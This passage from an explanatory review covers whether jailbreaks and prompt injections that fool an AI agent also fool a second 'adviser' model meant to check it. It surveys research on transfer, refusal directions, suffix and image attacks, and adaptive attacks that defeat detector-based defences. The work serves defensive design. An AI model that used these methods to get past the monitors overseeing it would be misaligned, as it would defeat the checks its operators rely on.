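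The score depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so rotating all of one model's representations together would not change it. In Stevinson and colleagues' theory, such a rotation does not change a network's weaknesses either.

The measure comes from Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola's work on the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same internal representation of the world. Other researchers dispute how far this goes. If the hypothesis is right, and if similar representations do bring similar weaknesses, it will become harder for developers to choose an adviser that doesn't share the agent's weaknesses, whichever company makes it.

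### What the correlation shows

The experiment covered 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and had each model answer every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a fully helpful response to the harmful request.

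A jailbreak's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. Angell and colleagues counted a jailbreak as having worked on the target model if its success was at least 0.5, so one answer scoring 0.5 or more was enough.

That threshold makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, but it overstates the risk when an adviser answers only once. The ten answers often disagreed, and for nearly a fifth of the prompts they included both a 0 and a 1, so the same adviser could stop an attack on one occasion and approve it on another.

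For each source and target model, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a jailbreak's strength against the source predicted whether it would beat the target. They used a statistic called the AUROC, which is the probability that a random jailbreak that beat the target was stronger against the source than a random one that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength against the source predicts success no better than chance, while 1 means that every jailbreak that beat the target was stronger against the source than every one that failed. They calculated the AUROC for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair.

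Every pair of models with a high overlap also had a high AUROC. Pairs with a low overlap varied widely, and in some of them strength on one model still predicted success on the other well. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where the points lay close to a rising straight line.

The tighter result rests on only six models, which form 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. It shows that overlap predicts the statistic better for larger models, not that larger models are more alike. Angell and colleagues also measured overlap 80 percent of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, so the correlation may look somewhat stronger than if they had fixed the depth in advance.

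A bigger difficulty for anyone choosing an adviser is that the AUROC is not a transfer rate. The two can even point in opposite directions. Here are two imaginary pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 jailbreaks:

| | Resistant adviser | Gullible adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that fool the agent | 200 | 800 |
| Jailbreaks that fool the adviser | The 10 that are strongest against the agent | 800, regardless of strength against the agent |
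| AUROC | 1.0 | about 0.5 |
| Adviser fooled, given agent fooled | 5% | 80% |
| Jailbreaks that fool both | 10 | about 640 |

The resistant adviser has a perfect AUROC because the few jailbreaks that fool it are the ones the agent handles worst, but it still catches 95 percent of the attacks that fool the agent. The gullible adviser misses most of those attacks, even though its AUROC is no better than chance.

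Angell said in the talk that the jailbreaks' success rates were mostly low, so a high AUROC in this study may often have coincided with few joint failures. A developer can use the finding to identify which attacks to worry about, but not to estimate how many will fool both models. If the agent and adviser are alike, the attacks that fool the agent most reliably are the most likely to fool the adviser too.

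A listener at the talk also objected that a model represents ordinary prompts almost identically before and after its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, yet only the trained version refuses. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but said they made it more striking to find any correlation using harmless prompts. The objection matters in practice because a developer could give a copy of the agent's model extra training in spotting fraud and use it as the adviser. The two models would have very similar representations, but the adviser might still resist attacks that fool the agent.

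### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Models in the same family had higher overlaps than models in different families. But models in the same family also tend to share training data, and developers often train the smaller ones on the larger ones' answers, so the correlation could come from this shared training rather than from the representations themselves. To separate these explanations, Angell and colleagues tried to make unrelated models more alike.

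The researchers used distillation, training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers. The student and teacher in each of three pairs came from different model families. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals, because this kind of retraining otherwise tends to erase a model's safety training. None of the training data showed how the teacher responds to a harmful request or a jailbreak.

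The overlap rose in all three pairs. It rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters learned from a Gemma model with 27 billion. This means the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose. Jailbreaks that were strong against the student became more successful on the teacher on average, both in the fixed collection and among suffixes optimised against the student. In the talk, Angell described the gains as marginal for the smallest models and larger for the bigger ones. The result supports what Zou and colleagues suspected about Vicuna, that attacks developed on an imitation of a model transfer to that model better than attacks developed on an unrelated one, even when the imitation was trained only on harmless answers.

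The experiment's implications for an agent and its adviser are less clear. The teacher never changed, so the jailbreaks in the fixed collection worked as well against it after the student's training as before. The transfer rate could rise only because a different set of those jailbreaks now worked on the student, which could happen if the student became safer.

In an example from Angell, a well-known jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character had a strength of almost 0.9 against a Qwen student, while the student's Llama teacher resisted it. After training on the teacher's harmless answers, the student became much better at refusing the jailbreak.

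Suppose that 100 attacks fool an agent and 40 of them also fool its adviser. The developer then trains the agent on the adviser's answers, and the agent learns to resist 50 of the 60 attacks that fooled only it. The transfer rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent, because 40 of the remaining 50 attacks fool both models. But the number of joint failures is still 40, and the agent on its own is safer than before. Training can also pass weaknesses from the teacher (here, the adviser) to the student (the agent), which would increase joint failures. The attacks' average success rate against the teacher doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

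The experiment also leaves some doubt about the cause, because distillation changes a model's style, knowledge and readiness to refuse as well as its representations. Overlap rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured overlap at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They tested only three pairs, with one training setup for each.

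Distillation within a family had almost no effect on overlap, probably because the models were already so alike. An agent and an adviser from one company may be just as alike. Developers who rent both models usually can't measure the overlap, because that requires access to internal activations. They can only try attacks on one model and then repeat them on the other.

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should not depend on refusals trained into the model, and recommend adding separate classifiers to check its output. Such a classifier is a kind of adviser that answers one narrow question. Their experiments did not include any, so a classifier built from a similar model might still share the weakness it is meant to guard against.

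### Role play transfers better than ciphers

Among the 33 kinds of jailbreak, Angell and colleagues found that persona-style ones transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Persona-style jailbreaks wrap the request in a plausible story or role, or claim a respectable purpose for it, while cipher-based ones disguise the wording, for example by encoding it. In the talk, Angell grouped adversarial suffixes with the ciphers and said the suffixes were less successful and less transferable than the original work had suggested.

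Their explanation is that persona jailbreaks work through the ordinary meaning of language, which different models represent in much the same way, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. Nakkiran found a similar contrast in experiments with images, where attacks that exploited one network's peculiarities hardly ever worked on another.

A simpler possible reason for the ciphers' poor results is that the second model could not read some of them. A model can give a harmful answer to a disguised request only if it can work out what the request says. Angell showed an example in which a model misread a garbled request and replied with harmless general advice. A more capable adviser might understand such requests and lose this accidental protection.

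### What a suffix does inside a model

The overlap measure treats each model as a whole and doesn't show what a jailbreak does when a model processes it. Research on the refusal direction explains this in more detail, at least for suffixes.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in the space of its activations. Researchers find this direction by giving the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other:

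v = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts)

Adding v to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing v makes it answer harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues also found that an adversarial suffix suppressed activity along v. They studied only one suffix on one small model because they had trouble finding suffixes that worked across many requests and models.

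Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, did this on a much larger scale. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 100 suffixes on each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of their evidence is therefore about transfer from one request to another within the same model.

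They calculated three statistics for each combination. In a simplified example with two dimensions, v has length 1 and points along the horizontal axis. A harmful request alone puts the model's activations at (5, 1), and adding a suffix moves them to (2, 5).

- The request's refusal connectivity is its position along v before the attacker adds anything, which is 5 here. A request further along v looks more like something to refuse.
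- The suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activations back along v. Here it is 5 − 2 = 3.
- The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves them at right angles to v. Here it is 5 − 1 = 4.

Ball and colleagues then estimated how each statistic relates to the odds that the suffix works. The table below converts their results into multipliers, which show how the odds change when one statistic rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. Tripling the odds raises a 10 percent chance of success to 25 percent, and multiplying them by 37 raises it to about 80 percent.

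| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | × 0.28 | × 21 | × 1.3 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | × 0.008 | × 32 | × 0.46 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | × 0.25 | × 37 | × 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | no clear effect | × 2.9 | × 1.7 |
| Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, tried on Qwen 2.5 | × 0.28 | × 3.8 | × 1.7 |

In every row, jailbreaks succeed more often when the suffix pushes the request further away from refusal. In three of the four models, requests that already lie far along the refusal direction are harder to jailbreak, although for Qwen and Llama 2 this appears only after accounting for the suffix's effect. Sideways movement matters less, and its effect is positive in some models and negative in others.

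Similarity between requests did little to predict whether a suffix made for one would work on another. It explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success for every model, while the three statistics and their interactions explained between 19 and 69 percent. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. These results don't conflict with those of Angell and colleagues, who compared models rather than requests.

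There is much less evidence about transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on the Llama model, which is harder to jailbreak, transferred better to the Qwen model than suffixes made on Qwen did to Llama. So few of the Qwen suffixes worked on Llama that they found no significant effects in that direction. One pair of small models cannot establish that this asymmetry is general, but if it were, it would favour pairing an agent with an adviser that is harder to fool, since attacks made on the agent would transfer less well to the adviser.

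The suffix push also explains less than one might expect from its large multipliers. Researchers measure it in the model under attack, at the end of the prompt and just before the answer begins, when the model may already be on course to comply. The push may therefore show only that the suffix worked, and it does not explain why the same string should move two separately trained models in the same way.

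### One mechanism or several

Similar representations could supply that missing step. Both models receive the same text from the attacker. If they represent it similarly, it may move both of them away from refusal, even though the refusal direction has different coordinates in each. The shared text seems to be important, because *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reported in 2025 that attacks built directly in one language model's internal activations jailbroke that model but did not transfer.

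On this reading, the two accounts describe different parts of one process. Some independent evidence supports a common final stage. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a direction in activation space from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make jailbreaks from other classes, with quite different wording, less effective. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably lower a model's internal estimate of how harmful a request is.

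Angell suspects that jailbreaks have several causes, and that this is why researchers have not found one mechanism that explains them all. Suffixes fit the refusal-direction account well. They may also fit the theory of superposition, since a string of odd fragments could activate many overlapping features that together suppress refusal. Angell thinks persona jailbreaks set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless.

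Both views could be partly right. Different jailbreaks might ultimately lower a model's resistance in a similar way but through different steps, and whether an attack transfers would then depend on those steps. A persuasive story would transfer more easily than a nonsense string because it relies on meanings that most models learn, while the string relies on details that vary more between models. Nobody has yet tested this properly. Doing so would require measuring how far many kinds of jailbreak push models away from refusal, across many pairs of models whose representations overlap by a known amount.

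The invoice case has no trained refusal to overcome, so the refusal direction may play no part, and a suffix that suppresses it would gain the attacker little. Whether the email fools both the agent and the adviser depends on whether they understand it in the same way. Angell and colleagues tested jailbreaks, not prompt injections, so their results apply here only by analogy. But hidden instructions in an email are usually ordinary sentences, and so is a false story about an unpaid debt. If the explanation for why persona jailbreaks succeed is right, these attacks work through the kind of meaning that separately trained models are most likely to share.

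## The case that transfer is conditional and often fails

If attacks transfer between models because of shared meaning, those that don't rely on meaning should often fail to transfer, and many do fail. In repeated tests, nonsense suffixes and subtly altered images that worked on one model have usually worked on another only when the two models were closely related or the target was easy to fool. On this view, a developer can make it rare for the same attack to fool both an agent and its adviser, at least for some kinds of attack, by choosing an adviser that is unrelated to the agent.

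### Suffixes that fail on other models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the suffix search of Zou and colleagues and tested the suffixes it found on 13 open models. They counted only the increase in harmful answers that a suffix caused. They judged whether an answer was harmful with a trained classifier, while Zou and colleagues had used the cruder test of matching answers against set phrases.

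The suffixes came from the same combinations of source models that had worked best in the earlier research. They transferred to a few of the 13 models and failed on many others. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success against GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Transfer was worst to the six models whose safety training used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Making the suffixes on these models didn't improve transfer. Suffixes made on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa, so transfer wasn't guaranteed even within a model family.

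Models that had learned to refuse only by fine-tuning, which here means imitating example answers, were much easier to fool, though this was hard to see in their ordinary behaviour. Meade and colleagues trained one model to imitate the answers of Llama 2's chat version. On five sets of plain harmful requests, the imitation gave harmful answers 0.2 percent of the time and the original 0 percent. But a suffix search began to succeed against the imitation within its first few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to break. Suffixes made on other models also tended to transfer better to fine-tuned models.

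A cheap adviser trained on a robust model's answers may refuse the same plain requests without inheriting the model's robustness. In Meade and colleagues' experiments, imitation passed on the refusals but not the resistance to adversarial suffixes. Imitation can pass on some resistance, as it did for at least one role-play jailbreak in Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether two models share weaknesses, because the suffixes had little effect even on the models they were made on. Suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 model raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes made on both Llama 2 chat models together, two got no harmful answers from either. An agent and its adviser can't both be fooled unless the agent is, so a suffix that doesn't fool the model it was made on can't show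 whether an adviser would be fooled along with it.

Later search methods have raised the rates, but unevenly. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), suffixes made on Vicuna again did best on the kind of model that Vicuna imitates, succeeding 82 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did better than earlier suffixes on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, but their success rates there were still low.

A more varied set of source models helps the attacker. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2 to 22 percent when the researchers added source models that split text differently. Some failures therefore occur because a suffix depends on how one model splits text, and an attacker can partly correct for that without any access to the target. All the commercial models in these tests are now old.

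### Suffixes aimed at agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a setting closer to the invoice case. It used AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle email, bank transactions, travel bookings and workplace chat. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. Each injection was an ordinary instruction surrounded by nonsense text chosen by an automated search.

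Hofer and colleagues developed the injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They selected 20 pairs of user task and attacker's goal where some injections had worked on that model, then tried those injections unchanged on seven other models.

| Model | Success of injections made for one task | Success of injections made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
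| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The researchers kept only cases in which the source model had failed at least some of the time, so these figures are closer than an ordinary success rate to the probability that an attack that fools an agent also fools its adviser. They suggest that a larger model from the agent's own family would still fall for many of these attacks, while a GPT-5 or Claude model would fall for very few. However, the researchers tested the target models as agents and did not have any of them review a proposed action.

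The within-family figures may overstate how well the nonsense text transferred. On the banking tasks, a plain instruction on its own fooled Qwen3-4B about 20 percent of the time, so the larger Qwen models may sometimes have been following the instruction regardless of the nonsense text.

GPT-5's low rate also has more than one possible cause. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and revise injections in ordinary language to attack itself directly, and these succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-5 is hard to fool in general, so its low rate doesn't show how much its differences from Qwen contributed. The same uncertainty applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hofer and colleagues suggest that it may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do, but it may simply be easier to fool, and they didn't attack it directly for comparison.

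An adviser may resist attacks designed for the agent because it is hard to fool, or only because it differs from the agent. The reason matters once an attacker learns about the adviser and targets it directly, since an adviser that is hard to fool should still resist many of those attacks, while one that is merely different may not.

### Fine-tuned copies of one model

A developer might try to get a different adviser cheaply by fine-tuning a copy of the agent's model. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes made on base models from three families against copies adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The suffixes worked well on the base models and never on the adapted copies. But suffixes made directly on the adapted copies failed on them too, so the adaptation seems to have made the copies hard to fool with any suffix.

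Other fine-tuned copies keep more of their parent's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the internal representations of a public base model can predict which jailbreaks will transfer to a fine-tuned descendant. For descendants of a Llama 2 chat model, the predictions were right at least about 75 percent of the time, even for a descendant not used to train the predictor. An attacker who knows which public model a company started from therefore has useful information about the private version. Fine-tuning can produce an adviser with different weaknesses, but a developer would have to test whether it had.

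### Image jailbreaks that work on one model only

The most extensive failures involve vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 of these models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They looked for single images that would make a model comply with any harmful request paired with the image.

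Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models one at a time with adversarial images and succeeded every time, but the images had little or no effect on the other models. They transferred no better when the attacked model and the target shared a language model or a vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into vectors. The researchers then made images to fool eight models at once, an approach that had improved transfer in earlier research on classifiers and text. Each image fooled all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

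To find any transfer, they had to use models that were nearly identical. These models started from the same components with the same initial weights, and differed in one detail of their later training. Another AI model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were:

| Relation of the target to the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Target is the attacked model | about 15% | about 87.5% |
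| Target had additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Target had three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Target's training had two stages instead of one | no transfer | no transfer |

The third row compares a model with a later version of itself, and two more passes through the same data removed most of the attack's effect. When the researchers attacked eight of these closely related models together, the image transferred almost perfectly to the ninth, except when the ninth was the two-stage model.

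Schaeffer and colleagues made a serious effort to find transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, though they stress that they don't claim none can exist. The difficulty of transfer also offers no protection against an attacker who can practise on both models, since an image that fooled eight models took about as many steps to make as one that fooled a single model.

### The same function in different coordinates

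The failure of these images to transfer between models that combine vision and language is puzzling, because altered images transfer between classifiers and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 conference paper that extends work from 2025, offers the explanation that attacks on a model's inputs can transfer readily, but attacks on its internal vectors transfer only if the two models lay out those vectors in the same way.

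Two networks can give identical answers to every input while storing the input differently. In a small example, each network stores an input as two numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It refuses a request when the score is above 3. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, with its weights swapped to match.

| | Internal vector | Weights | Score | Score after an attack adds (−2, 0) to the vector |
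|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Second network | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 7 | 5 |

An attack on the internal vector works on the first network but fails on the second, because subtracting 2 from the vector's first number changes a different quantity in each. An attack on the input would have worked on both or neither.

The general version replaces the swap with any rotation or reflection of the internal space, written as a matrix Q. If φ(x) is the first network's internal vector for input x, and w is its list of weights, the two networks compute

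first network: w · φ(x)

second network: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The rotation cancels, so the outputs agree for every x. They must also agree for every altered input x + δ, which means that attacks on the input transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the scores change by different amounts:

change in the first network: wᵀδ

change in the second network: wᵀQδ

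The two are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning the rotation leaves w unchanged.

How much of the attack survives otherwise? The most damaging δ of a given length points along w (or directly against it, if the attacker wants to lower the score). The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = wᵀQw / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. If Q is a random rotation, the rotated version points in a random direction, and in a space with H dimensions the average size of R, ignoring its sign, is close to

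√(2/(πH))

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have internal vectors with 4,096 dimensions. For H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 0.0125. The attack's effect on the second network is about an eightieth of its effect on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. The probability that R is larger than 0.1 in either direction is less than 3 in a billion. The same geometry makes two unrelated gradients almost perpendicular in an image classifier.

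The proof shows that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its internal coordinates, so two models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same internal change. But its assumptions limit what it establishes about real attacks. Input attacks transfer perfectly in the proof because it assumes the two networks are the same function, whereas a real agent and adviser answer many inputs differently. Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, and training doesn't choose their coordinates at random. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences.

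### Tests on trained models

The 2025 version of the work tested the idea on real networks, using ten ResNet18 image classifiers to compare changes to the pixels with changes to internal activations. Both kinds of attack could defeat the network they were made for, but only the pixel changes transferred to the others.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that go directly into the model in place of words and need not correspond to any text. They made soft prompts of 80 vectors and tried them on other models whose vectors had the same length. The soft prompts could jailbreak their source model but failed on models from other developers.

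They then repeated the test on 13 versions of a single Llama model, the original and 12 snapshots from fine-tuning on three datasets. The soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. Given the same text, two versions produced vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Fine-tuning had left the original coordinates almost unchanged, which may also be why a fine-tuned adviser can keep so many of its parent's weaknesses.

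According to the proof, input attacks can transfer, and a picture is an input, so the argument needs another step to cover vision-language models. Many of these models join a ready-made vision encoder to a ready-made language model by training a connector between them. Text reaches every model as the same words, but a picture reaches the language model only after the connector has turned it into vectors, and each connector may do this differently. The researchers argue that a subtle change to a picture therefore acts like an attack on internal vectors. No two models they compared represented pictures in similar coordinates after the connector.

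They tested this by attacking at the point where the connector passes its vectors to the language model. These attacks transferred to other vision-language models, unlike attacks on the picture. They also tried text jailbreaks on vision-language models, which transferred with success rates from 0 to 100 percent depending on the target. That range supports the claim that text jailbreaks can transfer between models, but it gives a developer almost no help in predicting whether one will.

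The connector explanation also fits the oddest result from Schaeffer and colleagues, that even a group of eight close relatives yielded no image that worked on the model trained in two stages. In one-stage training, the connector and the language model learn together, while in two-stage training the connector learns alone first. The two procedures may produce connectors with different coordinates even when everything else starts out the same, which would explain the failure.

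### Image jailbreaks that do transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, produced the kind of image that Schaeffer and colleagues had been unable to find. They made a single image on one small open model, Qwen2-VL, and tried it on five others. Their comparison on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, included two earlier methods of making such images:

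| Attack | Success on the source model | Average success on five other models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Earlier method, image only | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Earlier method, image and text | 70.0% | 5.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | 72.7% | 52.2% |

The third row shows the same pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, where an attack succeeds on its source model and has no effect on other models. The last row shows that this pattern was specific to those attack methods and is not a general property of vision-language models.

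Cui and colleagues also changed the wording of the request, which accounts for some of the 52.2 percent. In a separate test on four of the five models, the new wording succeeded about a quarter of the time without the image and 58 percent of the time with it. Nearly all of the successes without the image came from one weakly protected model. On a newer Qwen model, adding the image raised the success rate from 0.4 to 35.8 percent, so the image's own effect clearly transferred.

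The effect on commercial models was smaller. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku on a milder set of requests, and the average success rate rose from 20 percent without the attack to 32.3 percent with it. All three are small models, and some of the increase may again have come from the wording.

Newer commercial models remain vulnerable to image attacks. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack whose success rate was higher than an earlier image attack's by 24.7 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27.3 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the method learns from the target's responses to earlier attempts, so it needs access to the target and isn't transfer in the strict sense.

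The images that transferred for Cui and colleagues contained visible shapes resembling letters, whereas images from a less constrained search looked like noise and worked only on the models used to make them. Cui and colleagues think the shapes transfer because developers commonly train vision-language models to read text in pictures. If so, the result is compatible with the explanation based on connectors. Two connectors may treat a faint pattern of noise quite differently yet both convey the same letter, since each must pass on what the picture contains for its model to be useful. An attack that uses content all the models recognise therefore doesn't require them to share coordinates.

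### How similar models can have different coordinates

Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between models with similar representations. In the soft-prompt experiments, independently developed models had almost unrelated internal vectors. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity.

For example, suppose two maps show the same town, one with north at the top and the other with east at the top. Both show the same buildings close together, and the instruction "go to the station" leads to the same place on both, but "move five centimetres up the page" leads to different places.

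The overlap score that Angell and colleagues used doesn't change when a model's internal representations are rotated, whereas the cosine in the soft-prompt experiments compares coordinates directly. The 2025 soft-prompt researchers also calculated centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that rotation doesn't affect. Between some independently developed models it was as high as 0.99, about the same as between fine-tuned versions of one model, even though the cosines were below 0.05. They used only 100 text samples, which can inflate this kind of score, but the contrast is what one would expect if the models had organised the same information in different coordinates.

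Each model converts text into its own internal representation, so a text attack can push two models towards the same mistake if they organise meanings alike. A soft prompt skips this conversion because it consists of vectors in one model's embedding space, and it fails on another model unless the two embedding spaces match.

This doesn't explain why nonsense suffixes, which are also text, usually fail to transfer between model families. Training teaches every model to answer everyday instructions sensibly, but nothing comparable makes two models respond alike to a string of random fragments. Similar behaviour on ordinary prompts is therefore probably a poor guide to how two models will handle a suffix.

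Attacks with ordinary meaning should then transfer more easily, as Angell and colleagues found for persona jailbreaks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) likewise reports that conversational attacks developed on one open model transferred unchanged to commercial models at high rates. Within its group of open models, attacks from stronger models often worked on weaker ones, but most attacks developed on the others failed against the largest model.

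*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes mismatched internal coordinates as a natural defence for systems built from several models. For an agent and its adviser, that defence protects against only some attacks. If the attacker sends a scanned invoice with imperceptible changes to its pixels, an adviser with a different connector will probably not respond to them as the agent did. If the scan or the accompanying email contains a readable instruction, both models receive the same words and the mismatch offers little protection. An adviser that is a copy of the agent's model has the same coordinates, so it lacks even the protection against altered pixels. Instructions written by a person in plain sentences also transfer more widely than machine-made suffixes.

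## The case that a determined attacker does not need transfer

The transfer rates so far describe attacks made for one model and tried unchanged on another. In the invoice case, this would be the work of an attacker who doesn't know the agent has an adviser. An attacker who does know can keep rewriting the email until it gets past both models. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to how a particular target or defence behaves. If adaptive attacks usually succeed, a low transfer rate gives little protection against them.

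### Two sets of emails

Let A be the set of emails that would make the agent propose the attacker's payment, and B the set that would make the adviser approve it. The attacker needs an email that is in both sets. Three questions about these sets are easy to confuse: how often an email written only to fool the agent also falls in B, whether the sets overlap, and how much effort it takes to find an email in the overlap.

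A transfer rate measures how often inputs that fool the agent also fool the adviser. It may be low because few inputs fool both, or because attackers who think only about the agent rarely try the ones that do. A developer who measures a transfer rate of 2 percent can't tell which explanation is right.

The image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied almost never transferred to other models, yet making one image that fooled eight models at once took hardly more work than making one that fooled a single model. The researchers had the weights of every model, though, which an attacker facing a commercial adviser would not have.

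Earlier research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors of altered images that other researchers had designed separately. An attacker who knew the whole system could evade all three with only slightly more distortion than the strongest detector required alone. Attacks adapted to one defence also tended to work on others, and He and colleagues suggested this might be why combining them added so little. That would fit the finding that image models are weak in many of the same directions.

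### What a second model adds to the cost

Suppose each try has a 5 percent chance of fooling the agent, and let c be the probability that an email that fools the agent also fools the adviser. If the tries are independent, the average number needed to fool both is

1 / (0.05 × c)

| Adviser fooled, given agent fooled (c) | Chance that one try fools both | Average tries needed | Tries for a 95% chance of success |
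|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.25% | 400 | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 40 | about 120 |
| 100% (the adviser adds nothing) | 5% | 20 | about 60 |

The adviser multiplies the attacker's work by 1/c, where c is the chance that the adviser fails when the agent does. An attack takes ten times as long against an adviser that fails independently of the agent as against one that fails half the time when the agent does. That delay is worth having, but it won't stop an attacker who has a program to write the emails.

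The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who can see which model rejected an email can work on one model at a time. In the ideal case, the attacker makes 20 tries to find an email that fools the agent, then tries 20 variations on it, all of which still fool the agent, to find one that also fools the adviser. That takes about 40 tries instead of 400, even though the two models fail independently. In practice, some changes meant to fool the adviser will stop the email from fooling the agent, so the attacker will usually need more than 40 tries.

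In an experiment at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of tries against a GPT-5-series model. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier tries than when it started afresh each time, and the advantage was greatest when it had many tries.

### What adaptive attacks have achieved

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

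Four of the defences use a separate detector model that reads the text and blocks anything suspicious, so they are the closest of the twelve to an adviser. To succeed, an attack had to get past the detector and also redirect the model behind it. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the detectors and 71 percent of the time against the fourth, and combining detectors didn't stop them.

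An adviser should do better than these detectors, at least three of which are small classifiers. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, and a detector given only such a notice can't block it without also blocking a lot of legitimate text. An adviser whose input shows that the agent is about to pay a stranger has more evidence. The attacker also had unusually good feedback, since the automated search received the detector's confidence score after every try.

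Keeping the adviser secret may not help much. Another of the twelve defences, MELON, runs the agent's model a second time on the same material but asks it only for a summary. If the second run attempts the same action as the first, the instruction to take that action probably came from the material, and MELON blocks it. The attack beat MELON 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

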